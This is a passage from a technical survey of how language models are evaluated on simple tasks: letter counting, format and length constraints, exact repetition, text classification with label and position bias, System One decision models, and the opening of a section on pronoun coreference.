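A wrong count usually means that the model answered without spelling the word out, or made a mistake while doing so, not that it is incapable of counting. By default, GPT-4o missed about one in six of Xu and Ma's questions about a single letter. It missed hardly any when it reasoned first, so most of its errors came from not using a method it already had.

A miscount is also a poor guide to a model's mathematical ability. Among the eight open models in Xu and Ma's table, the rank correlation between letter counting and solving GSM8K maths problems is about 0.05. Phi 3 had the best maths score but came fourth at counting, while Gemma 1 had the worst maths score but came third. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but extra training in mathematics did not clearly improve counting either.

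Training a model on one letter-counting task can make it worse at others. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count occurrences of a letter, its score on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its score fell from 57.8% to 35.0% on counting distinct letters, and from 74.6% to 64.4% on word length.

A miscount is more relevant to other work that depends on exact characters, such as correcting spelling or editing codes and serial numbers. But a model that counts letters well can still fail at these tasks. With thinking on, Qwen3.6 got every word length right but fewer than a third of the edit distances. Larni and colleagues also asked models to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time with four examples in the prompt, and Qwen3.6 never did.

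## Repetition, length and other format constraints

Format questions require the model's own output to have a certain length, certain letters or a certain number of repetitions, whereas letter-counting questions are about a word in the prompt. The content is trivial, so a model that doesn't answer 7777 when told to output "7" four times without separators either misread the instruction or failed to carry it out.

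### One correct output or many

Some format questions in S1-Bench have only one correct output, such as 7777, or GOOD for "good" in capitals. Others can be answered correctly with any of 9,000 four-digit numbers, dozens of animals with three-letter English names, or an unlimited number of sentences that contain "have lunch".

If only one output is correct, an evaluator can check for an exact match. Otherwise, the evaluator has to test whether the output has the required property. A program can easily check for a four-digit number, but it would need a list of animals to check for a three-letter animal. A program can also find "have lunch" in an output, but this doesn't show whether the phrase is part of a proper sentence. Zhang and colleagues leave these decisions to their lenient model judge.

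The model's task differs too, because it has to choose between possible answers when asked for a three-letter animal but not when asked to capitalise "good". The animal question gives no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog".

### Checking the output with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that avoids judges by using only instructions a short program can check. Each prompt contains one to three of these "verifiable instructions", which come in 25 types in nine groups.

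| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly a given number of bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a given number of times |
| Length | 4 | Answer in at most a given number of words |
| Changes of case | 3 | Write everything in lowercase |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
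| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. In Python, a check for the limit could look like this:

```python
def follows_instruction(response):
    return len(response.split()) < 487
```

The function splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns "true" if there are fewer than 487. The sample response gives the name John Gamgee, the place and the year in 11 words, so it passes. The same response with the wrong name would also pass, because the function checks only the length.

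Strict scoring applies the check to the response exactly as the model wrote it. This can be too harsh. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text make the check fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added loose scoring, which allows three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line. Each edit can be on or off, which gives eight versions of the response, and the model passes if any version does:

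$$\text{followed}_{\text{loose}}(r)=\text{followed}(r_1)\ \text{or}\ \text{followed}(r_2)\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ \text{followed}(r_8)$$

Loose scoring sometimes makes the opposite mistake. A response that exceeds a word limit can pass after the program deletes its first line.

Scores also depend on whether individual instructions or whole prompts are counted. Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on nine open models from the Qwen3 and Hunyuan families. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B scored highest, following every instruction in 76.5% of the prompts, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. Hunyuan-1.8B scored lowest, at 48.1%.

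### Constraints outside the standard list

IFEval's list of constraints is short and public, so developers can train models on exactly those 25 types. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested whether high IFEval scores carry over to other constraints in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to real, previously unreleased user requests. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request. The resulting benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts.

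By then, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its particular constraints rather than a general skill.

The gap alone doesn't prove this, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose challenging constraints, and even a model with a perfectly general skill would do worse on harder ones. Their training experiments are better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's constraints to a model's training raised its IFEval score but changed its IFBench score much less. They also trained a model on the same constraints with different numbers, such as a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the range used in the test.

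Training can improve how well models follow unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraints for training, combined them with IFEval's, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model whenever a program confirmed that it had followed them. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of responses, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Most models write a good recipe and break the rule, while models trained in this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Unlike a request to write "7" four times, a prompt like this doesn't test form alone, because the constraint conflicts with the content.

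Newer benchmarks increase difficulty by putting more constraints in each prompt. According to *LIFT* (2026), MOSAIC uses up to 20 per prompt and ComplexConstraints uses between 10 and 40. A model that fails one of these prompts may still be able to follow each constraint separately, so the results are weaker evidence about any single kind of instruction.

### Repeating text exactly

A language model writes one token at a time and has no separate counter. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, including a special one that ends the answer. To output 7777, it has to continue after three sevens and stop after four, so its internal state must differ between those two points. Keeping track of the count this way is easy with four sevens but much harder with 300.

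Models usually copy text by finding the place in the prompt that resembles what they have just written and continuing from there. In a random string, the last few letters normally occur in only one place, so the match identifies where to continue. In a run of 300 b's, every place looks the same. Grouping letters into tokens doesn't help much, because OpenAI's tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and the model still has to keep track of 75 identical items.

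In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. Some strings were random, some consisted of long runs of different letters, and some repeated a single letter throughout. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive ones, stopping early or writing far too much.

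With thinking off, Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 strings made of long runs, but it always returned something for random strings. When asked to copy 300 b's, it once wrote 79,984 characters. Each answer was limited to 20,000 tokens, which is 80,000 letters if each token holds four, so the model was probably still writing when it reached the limit.

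To study the cause, Guo and colleagues trained small networks only to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, and compared five standard ways of encoding position. Near the maximum length, the networks copied 75 to 100% of the random strings perfectly, but only 3 to 26% of the strings of one repeated letter. Another network predicted every letter correctly in 2,000-letter strings of one repeated letter, but never predicted the end in the right place.

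Rounding is part of the explanation. A network combines information about earlier tokens in sums, and a computer stores those sums with limited precision. If the computer keeps adding the same small amount and rounding, the total eventually stops changing. Guo and colleagues proved that, in some network designs, one more repeated token then has no effect on the prediction. If the network correctly writes another "b" at that point, it will go on writing b's until it runs out of space. The proof doesn't cover all five standard methods, and the methods it leaves out also failed, so this kind of rounding may not be the only cause.

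The networks succeeded when Guo and colleagues gave them a better way to track position, encoding each token's distance from the start of the string as its remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Position 300 becomes 0, 6, 3 and 1, and position 301 becomes 1, 0, 4 and 2. Each combination repeats only after 5,005 positions. These networks copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters perfectly and did nearly as well up to 5,000. Just past 5,005, accuracy fell sharply on random strings and on those with long runs, which suggests that the networks were using the remainders to track position.

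*Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) separates repetition from length more directly, in speech models. It pairs each repetitive text with a control that has the same number of sentences and words but never uses the same word twice in a row. Six text-to-speech models read 18.2% of the texts with at least six repetitions exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the controls.

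Text models also often drift into unrelated text when told to repeat a single word. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a mechanism that makes a model give unusually strong attention to the first token. Fluent writing depends on this mechanism, but long repetition disrupts it. A targeted change to the network fixed the problem without making the model worse overall.

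All of these failures involve far more repetition than S1-Bench requires, so a model that fails to write four sevens probably misinterpreted the instruction.

### Writing to a given length

Writing exactly 500 words is harder than it sounds, even without repetition. Words vary in how many tokens they contain, so counting tokens would not give the word count. The model also has to plan ahead so that the text ends naturally near the target.

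Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 tasks, such as answering questions, summarising documents and writing stories. Each task came with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction: exactly, at most or at least that length. They first calculated the deviation from the target:

$$D=\frac{\text{actual length}-\text{target length}}{\text{target length}}$$

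For exact targets, they then converted the deviation into a score:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5D} & \text{if the text is too short}\\[2pt] 100\,e^{-2D} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a target of 1,000 words, a 900-word text scores 61 and a 1,100-word text scores 82. The penalty is smaller for texts over the target because a user can delete the excess.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4 on exact targets and missed the requested length by 13% on average. GPT-4o scored 49.1 and missed by 31%. Most models did reasonably well with short targets and much worse with long ones. Upper limits were far easier, with GPT-4o scoring 97.0, but a very short answer satisfies any upper limit. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

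*LIFEBench* attributes the errors mainly to models misjudging how many words they have already written. Thinking gives a model the chance to draft the text and adjust its length before answering, but it helped only some models. With thinking, the score on exact targets rose from 55.4 to 61.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 52.1 to 57.7 for Qwen3-235B. It stayed almost the same for Qwen3-32B and fell from 48.4 to 44.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

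### Two wrong answers from S1-Bench

Zhang and colleagues reproduce two failed answers to format questions from S1-Bench, along with the models' thinking. In the first, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had to write four sevens joined together. In its thinking, it starts by looking for a way to repeat the digit without joining the digits, contrary to the question, and settles on "mathematical operations". Its final answer is 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 28, with the explanation that this uses the number four times in a row without separators.

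The model counted correctly, since its sum contains exactly four sevens, but it mistakenly treated a request for output as a maths problem. This may come from its training, because DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The answer would fail even under lenient marking because it doesn't contain 7777.

In the second case, Hunyuan-T1, a reasoning model from Tencent, had to give an English word for an animal with only three letters. The question was in Chinese. The thinking goes through these stages:

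1. It suggests "cat" and "dog" straight away and spells both out to confirm that they have three letters.
2. It notes that the user probably wants only one word, but continues with "ant", "ape", "bat", "fox", "rat" and "cow". It rejects "bear", "fish", "lion", "tiger" and "sheep" as too long.
3. It considers which answer would be the most typical and which the most interesting, and whether to use a capital letter.
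4. It checks the spelling of several candidates again.
5. It speculates that the user may be testing whether it knows animals other than cats and dogs.
6. It leans towards "fox", because not everyone would think of it immediately.

The model spelled out several other candidates in its thinking, but its final answer, "Wolf", has four letters and doesn't appear there. Such failures are rare for Hunyuan-T1, which answered 99.91% of its 2,110 S1-Bench samples correctly and got about two wrong.

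Zhang and colleagues attribute the long search to the number of possible answers. Among the format questions, reasoning models wrote most on length, character and sentence constraints. These questions have a huge number of correct answers, each easy to check. The models quickly find one but keep exploring alternatives. The Hunyuan-T1 transcript fits this description. Because any three-letter animal would do, the model added criteria with no clear answer, such as whether the animal was typical or interesting.

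*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that this style is typical of models trained to think. These models tested hypotheses in 22 to 52% of their responses, compared with 4 to 18% for similar models without that training. They also corrected themselves and expressed uncertainty much more often. The two groups planned about equally often on the text benchmarks.

Having many correct answers may prolong the search, but most models evidently manage to end it. The 82-fold increase in length that Zhang and colleagues report for English format questions depends heavily on four models, the three in the s1.1 family and Light-R1-32B, which averaged about 1,900 to 2,200 tokens. The other 24 models averaged about 400 tokens on these questions, fewer than in any other category. The open and closed questions also differ in content, so a fairer test would vary only the number of correct answers,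 for example by asking for any three-letter animal and then for one that begins with "c" and purrs.

### Whether thinking weakens instruction following

In both transcripts, the thinking led the model away from an easy answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens more generally by running models on IFEval with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt lowered accuracy for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, which combines constraints that depend on each other, every model did worse with the prompt.

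Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning often hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. They also measured the models' attention to the words of the constraint during the answer, and found that it was lower after reasoning. The lower attention is a plausible cause of the errors, but the measurement doesn't show that it produced them.

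A prompt to reason step by step is itself an extra instruction, so it could affect the answer in other ways. Senthil Kumar avoided this problem by switching the models' built-in thinking mode on and off. A program checked only the final answer. With thinking on, the share of prompts the models got entirely right fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for the five Qwen3 models. It rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three of the four Hunyuan models and did not change for the fourth.

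These small changes conceal larger ones in both directions. Between 10 and 24% of the prompts went from pass to fail or from fail to pass, depending on the model. (Some would probably have changed with any small difference in the input.) Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how the Qwen3 results had shifted:

- **Planning constraints** require the model to keep track of the whole answer, for example to reach a number of words or use a letter a certain number of times. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points.
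- **Precision constraints** fail because of a single slip, such as one comma, one capital letter or one word after the required ending. Thinking lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points.
- **Neutral constraints**, such as including a keyword, showed no consistent change.

Grouping constraints by their results guarantees some difference between the groups, so the pattern needs to be tested on other models. It held for all four Hunyuan models, which gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning constraints and lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision constraints.

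Much of the loss in precision comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to around 2. In most of the Qwen3 models, the average answer length grew but the median hardly changed, so a minority of much longer answers probably caused many of the failures.

In the few cases where thinking turned a pass into a fail on a planning constraint, the thinking was on average more relevant to the rule than in the successful cases. The models apparently covered the rule in their thinking and then broke it in the answer, so forgetting it while thinking doesn't seem to be the main problem. This is compatible with the finding of Li and colleagues, who measured attention while the models wrote the answer.

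*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that allowing longer reasoning in training improved models' maths scores but made them worse at following instructions. It suggests that this is partly because long reasoning puts more distance between the instruction and the answer.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that the Qwen3 models did better with thinking on when instructions went against patterns learned in training. On ordinary IFEval prompts, models from the same family had lost accuracy with thinking on. The proposed reason for the difference is that a model answering immediately defaults to those patterns, while a model that thinks first can identify that the instruction calls for something else.

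## Classifying sentiment, entities, topics and sentence types

In a classification probe, the model reads a short text and chooses which of the given labels fits it. Zhang and colleagues limit the analysis questions in S1-Bench to those whose answers follow directly from the prompt, such as whether "I hate rainy days" expresses a positive or a negative emotion. The model doesn't need to recall a fact about the world or write text of a particular length or form. If it answers "positive", it has probably misread the sentence, unless something else in the question, such as the order of the labels, influenced its choice.

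Seven of the eight analysis subcategories use this two-option form. The eighth is about what a pronoun refers to, and its example names no options. The table lists the printed example for each of the seven, the ability it should show, and the cue that reveals the answer.

| Type | Text and options | Ability it should show | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "I hate rainy days": positive or negative | Judging feeling from tone and word choice | "hate" |
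| Named entity | "1821" in "Napoleon died in 1821": time or place | Recognising what kind of thing an expression names | Four digits |
| Topic | "The stock market rose 2% today": finance or technology | Identifying the subject of a text | "stock market" |
| Language | "hello": English or Japanese | Telling languages apart by script and vocabulary | Latin letters |
| Intent | "I'm sorry I'm late": apologize or blame | Working out what a speaker is trying to do | "sorry" |
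| Sentence type | "Close the door!": imperative or interrogative | Recognising a command or question by its form | No question mark |
| Grammar | "The apple was eaten": active or passive | Recognising properties such as voice and tense | "was eaten" |

The question in every row can be answered from a single cue, so a correct answer is weak evidence of the broader ability. A program that searched for the word "hate" would get the first question right but fail on "I hate how much I love this song". The language question only loosely fits the rule that the answer must follow from the prompt, since the model must already know that "hello" is an English word.

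*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on customer-support tickets generated by a program, so the correct labels are certain. Using such cues, simple text-search rules sent 99% of the tickets to the right queue, about as many as the best models did. The models differed much more on priority, which depends on a rule stated in the question: start with the urgency of the request, add one level if the customer is angry, and add another for an enterprise account. Two versions of Laya, a small model built for classification, got only 34 to 38% of the priorities right, when always giving the most common level would have scored 34%.

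### What the two-option form leaves out

In the original research task of named entity recognition, the system reads a whole text, finds every name, place and date (such as "1821") on its own, marks where each one begins and ends, and labels it. In "The Bank of England opened an office in Leeds", it has to mark "Bank of England" as one organisation, without marking "England" as a place, and also find "Leeds".

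Researchers usually score this task with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked entities that are correct) and recall (the share of actual entities that the system found). If a system correctly marks "Leeds", one of two entities, and nothing else, its precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 67%. The S1-Bench question tests only the last step, labelling an expression already identified, and offers only two labels.

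Simple intent and topic questions are also easier than those in standard classification sets. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) combines 22 of these sets, including BANKING77, which sorts messages from bank customers into 77 intents, and a set of political texts with 56 topics. Choosing among 77 closely related intents requires much finer distinctions than deciding whether "I'm sorry I'm late" is an apology or an accusation.

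A question with two options, one of them correct, can't show whether a model can reject both labels when neither fits. Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice instead of text, chose "none of the above" only about half the time.

Scores are therefore lower on fuller tasks. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged just under 80% on text classification, while most large reasoning models score above 99% on S1-Bench. Some of that difference comes from mistakes in *System1-Arena*'s answer keys, which use labels from existing datasets.

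### Guessing and balance

With two labels, a random guess is right half the time. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2s-1$$

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 84.4% on the analysis questions in S1-Bench and 75.2% on the knowledge questions. If every analysis question had two options and all the errors came from guessing, the model would have answered only about 69% of the analysis questions correctly without guessing, which is lower than its knowledge score. Neither assumption is quite true, but the calculation shows that raw scores on two-option and open questions aren't directly comparable.

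Asking the same question five times helps detect random guessing, since a guesser has only a 1 in 32 chance of being right every time, but it doesn't detect a model that always picks the first option. The first option is correct in five of the seven examples in the table, so this model would score 71% on them without reading the texts.

Seven examples are too few to show that the first option is correct more often than the second across S1-Bench. If the order were random, the first option would still be correct in at least five of seven examples about 23% of the time. Even if the question writers had avoided an imbalance, the validator test could have created one, because a validator that leaned towards the first option would fail more of the questions where the second was correct, and those questions would be dropped. This probably happened rarely, if at all, because the answers are so obvious.

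### Order, wording and frequency

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position in a list. *PerSo* (2026) had 15 models choose between two people trying to persuade someone, listed in random order. Twelve models picked the first person 45 to 58% of the time, while the other three picked the second 60 to 65.5% of the time. An AI shopping agent in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to base the choice on. Position therefore matters most when the choice is close, which is not the case for the S1-Bench questions because their answers are clear.

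Larger models seem less affected by the position of the correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) kept the correct answer in the same one of four positions throughout a test and compared scores between positions. Scores for the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, varied much less than those of the other models. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the bias for almost all models, but *GYROval* (2026) reports that it doesn't remove the bias completely. *GYROval* also cites a study in which 43 models favoured the letter A even when the options were in random order, so randomising the order alone can leave a bias towards the label itself.

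The wording of a label can also affect a model's answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are biased towards some labels because of how many tokens the labels contain, regardless of the text. Unfamiliar terms can cause errors too. If a model gets "imperative or interrogative" wrong but "command or question" right, it can identify the sentence type, and the error comes from the grammatical terms.

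Rewording the rest of the question can change accuracy a lot, even when the labels stay the same. In the ticket test, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across wordings of the priority rule that had the same meaning. On possible phishing emails, its accuracy was 23 points lower when it was asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" than when it was asked whether the message was phishing.

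How often a label appears can affect both a model's answers and its score. If a prompt contains five worked examples labelled "positive" and one labelled "negative", a model may lean towards "positive" on the next text. *TriCalRAG* (2026) attributes this finding to Zhao and colleagues. A model's answers can also reflect a fixed estimate of how common a label is. When Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry tickets to 80%, both versions of Laya still treated anger as rare and became less accurate. If one label is correct for 80% of a test's questions, a model that always chooses it scores 80%, so an evaluator needs either equal numbers of questions for each label or a separate score for each label.

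### Measuring and correcting label bias

Label bias is a model's tendency to favour certain labels whatever the text says. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured it on 279 tasks with ten models, using two scores. For the bias score, they average the probability *p̄*(*y*) that the model gives each label *y*, counting texts from every true class equally. With *n* labels,

$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar{p}(y)-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

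A model that gives "positive" an average probability of 0.65 on a balanced set has a bias score of 0.15, where 0 means no bias.

The other score compares accuracy between classes. If *a*ᵢ is the accuracy on texts whose correct label is *i*, and *a* is the overall accuracy, the relative standard deviation is

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-a)^2}$$

Every model had an average RSD of at least 0.6 when the prompt contained no more than two worked examples. On a balanced two-label task, a model would have an RSD of 0.6 if it got 100% of the positive texts right and 25% of the negative ones. Most of its 62.5% overall accuracy, which could be mistaken for modest skill, would come from answering "positive" too often. Eight worked examples lowered the RSD to around 0.4, and more examples hardly helped.

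One way to correct the bias is contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the instructions and labels, replaces the text with "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Since "N/A" has no sentiment, any preference must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model. As *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) sets out, the evaluator then divides the probabilities for the real text by these values:

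$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y)\propto\frac{p_{\text{text}}(y)}{p_{\text{N/A}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is "negative".

Reif and Schwartz found that the correction improved accuracy little or not at all, and made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. A likely reason is that a model's bias on "N/A" differs from its bias on ordinary texts. They got better results by estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the worked examples in the prompt. Their models had 7 to 40 billion parameters and are now old, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones.

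Calibration also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. An evaluator can instead ask each question with the options in every possible order, which takes only two runs for a two-option question. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) used a similar method with Qwen3.5-27B on 8,359 decisions with up to 16 options, placing each option in every position. The model's top answer changed at least once on 37.5% of the decisions. Averaging over the positions raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%. Averaging removes the effect of position but not the model's other errors, which may be why the gain was small even though many answers changed.

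Reports should show the results for each option order separately. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% over the two orders and chooses each label half the time, so its averages look the same as random guessing. But it never gets both versions of a question right, whereas a random guesser does so a quarter of the time. Giving credit only when both answers are correct therefore distinguishes a model that always picks the same position from one that guesses, and both from one that can classify the text.

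### Language models against trained classifiers

Before language models could follow instructions, researchers usually classified text by training a small model on thousands of labelled examples. These classifiers are still hard to beat when examples are available. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared language models that had seen no labelled examples with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained for the task. According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, RoBERTa led by 11.8 percentage points on ATIS, a set of air-travel requests, and tied on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant.

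The language models were better at recognising requests that fit none of the intents. They are also more practical when labelled examples are scarce or the list of labels keeps changing, because a trained classifier needs further training to use a new list.

Aarab tested 38 models without labelled examples from the tasks, to remove the advantage of training. The BTZSC datasets cover sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, but not entity recognition. Six of them are sentiment sets, drawn from sources such as film reviews and financial news. The main score is macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

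Language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters scored up to 0.67 and did especially well on topics. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a model designed to sort search results by relevance, scored highest at 0.72. It treats the text as a search query and each label description as a possible result. This suggests that matching a text to a label doesn't require a generative model, though the comparison leaves out the much larger frontier models. Some models may also have been trained on these public datasets.

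A trained classifier can also show how little is needed to answer a question. Sharma and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on about 6,000 support tickets and 2,000 emails from the same program that generated the test. It answered every test question correctly, including those on priority, where Laya had done barely better than always giving the same answer. They take this as evidence that the questions are solvable and unambiguous. But DistilBERT never received the question, and its training texts came from the same templates as the test texts, so it could have learned the templates' patterns without learning to apply a written rule.

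### What thinking adds

Ding and colleagues wanted to know when a model needs to think before choosing an option. They used models that can answer with or without thinking, and in both cases read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so that differences in how the model writes its answer would not affect the results. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy when it answered directly and after up to 4,096 thinking tokens.

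| Set | Task | Direct | After thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | Identify a bank customer's intent | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| CLINC150 | Identify the intent of a request to an assistant | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| WANLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 75.5% | 81.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve varied reasoning problems | 70.6% | 94.8% |

The gain on BANKING77 is about seven of 486 messages, too few to mean much alone. But all four Qwen models in the study improved on all three classification sets, so the benefit is probably real. These gains are much smaller than those on BIG-Bench Hard, where each model gained at least 23 points. On multi-step arithmetic problems that Ding and colleagues generated, Qwen3.5-27B went from 37.5% to 100%.

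The difference makes sense because a message about a missing bank card has no intermediate results to work out, and if the model can't tell two similar intents apart, rereading the message may not help. (The intent scores aren't comparable with published ones, since Ding and colleagues offered only some of the labels for each message.)

Thinking is also slow. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, took about 0.15 seconds to answer directly and a median of 30 seconds with thinking. Ding and colleagues therefore tried a system that uses thinking only when the direct answer has low confidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, it reached 81.6% accuracy, close to the 82.7% from thinking every time, but it still used 81% as many thinking tokens. Low confidence indicates that a model is likely to be wrong, but doesn't show whether thinking will correct the error. On chess puzzles, the system used thinking 97.8% of the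 time, and thinking raised accuracy only from 40.4% to 45.8%.

A small amount of thinking can make a model less accurate than no thinking at all. Chen and colleagues limited the thinking of four open models on 87 tasks, many of them classification. One model's accuracy fell from 69.7% without thinking to 56.3% with a limit of 128 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but it also became more overconfident, with its average confidence rising from 81.4% to 97.4%.

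### System One decision models

In 2026, several developers released models that make choices without writing anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines a System One decision model as one whose main output is a bounded decision, such as a label, a score or a probability, without free-form text. The name comes from psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. S1-Bench is named after the same idea, but it tests whether reasoning models can answer easy questions correctly in few tokens.

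Jev, from TypeSafe AI, introduced the format. A user supplies a text and one or more questions, each answered with yes or no, on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or from up to 255 named options. The model processes the input once and returns a probability for every option. The seven two-option questions from S1-Bench would fit this format unchanged.

On the text-classification tasks in System1-Arena, Jev scored 73.0%, slightly above the small general model GPT-6 Luna at 72.4% and below Claude Opus 5.5 at 79.7%. Laya, which has only 421 million parameters, scored 47.2%, so the format alone doesn't make a model a good classifier. Across all the tasks that involve judging a fixed input, 1,000 requests cost about 5 cents with Jev and $10.38 with Claude.

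*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tests what these models can do beyond labelling a text by turning 24 established psychology experiments into choices between listed options. Hou tested Jev and seven open models, four of which (Laya, Intern-Decision, Nox and CLM) are System One decision models. Of 26 performance measures, Laya failed to beat random choice on 17, CLM on 13, and Intern-Decision and Nox on three each.

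One classification experiment requires the model to learn two categories from earlier examples and feedback. Nox got 94.5% right, Jev 87.4% and Intern-Decision 65.0%, while CLM and Laya scored about 50%, the same as guessing. A model already knows the categories "positive" and "negative" from training, so sorting texts into them correctly is little evidence that it can learn new ones.

All five models had trouble when the correct rule changed. In a card-sorting test with four options, they scored between 25.5% and 32.1%, while people scored 50%. Claude models that could think before answering scored 64 to 66% on a sample of 74 decisions, so the feedback in the text was enough to learn from, although the models didn't all give their answers in the same way.

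Another experiment let the models uncover information without penalty before a route was chosen. Laya, Intern-Decision and CLM chose "stop" immediately every time. They may not account for how information could help later, but "stop" was always the first option, so Hou could not rule out position bias.

Hou also compared Intern-Decision with Qwen3.5-4B, the general model its developers trained it from. Intern-Decision was reliably better on 19 of the 26 measures and worse on two, but it was no faster when both models answered in the same way. In one experiment, Qwen took a median of 16 seconds to write a free-text response and 0.05 seconds to choose directly. Generating a single token took at most 2% longer than a direct choice. The speed comes almost entirely from not writing a long response, so an ordinary language model can classify a sentence about as quickly if it only has to output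 a label.

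## Working out what a pronoun refers to

The eighth analysis subcategory in S1-Bench covers coreference. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", in which "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person. "Robert" is the antecedent, the expression that the pronoun points back to. The referent is the person or thing in the world that the expressions refer to.

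A pronoun can have a referent without an antecedent. In "They've closed the road again", the speaker hasn't named the people who closed it.

### The cues that settle a pronoun

| Cue | Sentence | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Anna phoned Peter because he was late. | Peter | "He" doesn't fit Anna |
| Number | The keys were under the book, so I moved it. | The book | "It" is singular |
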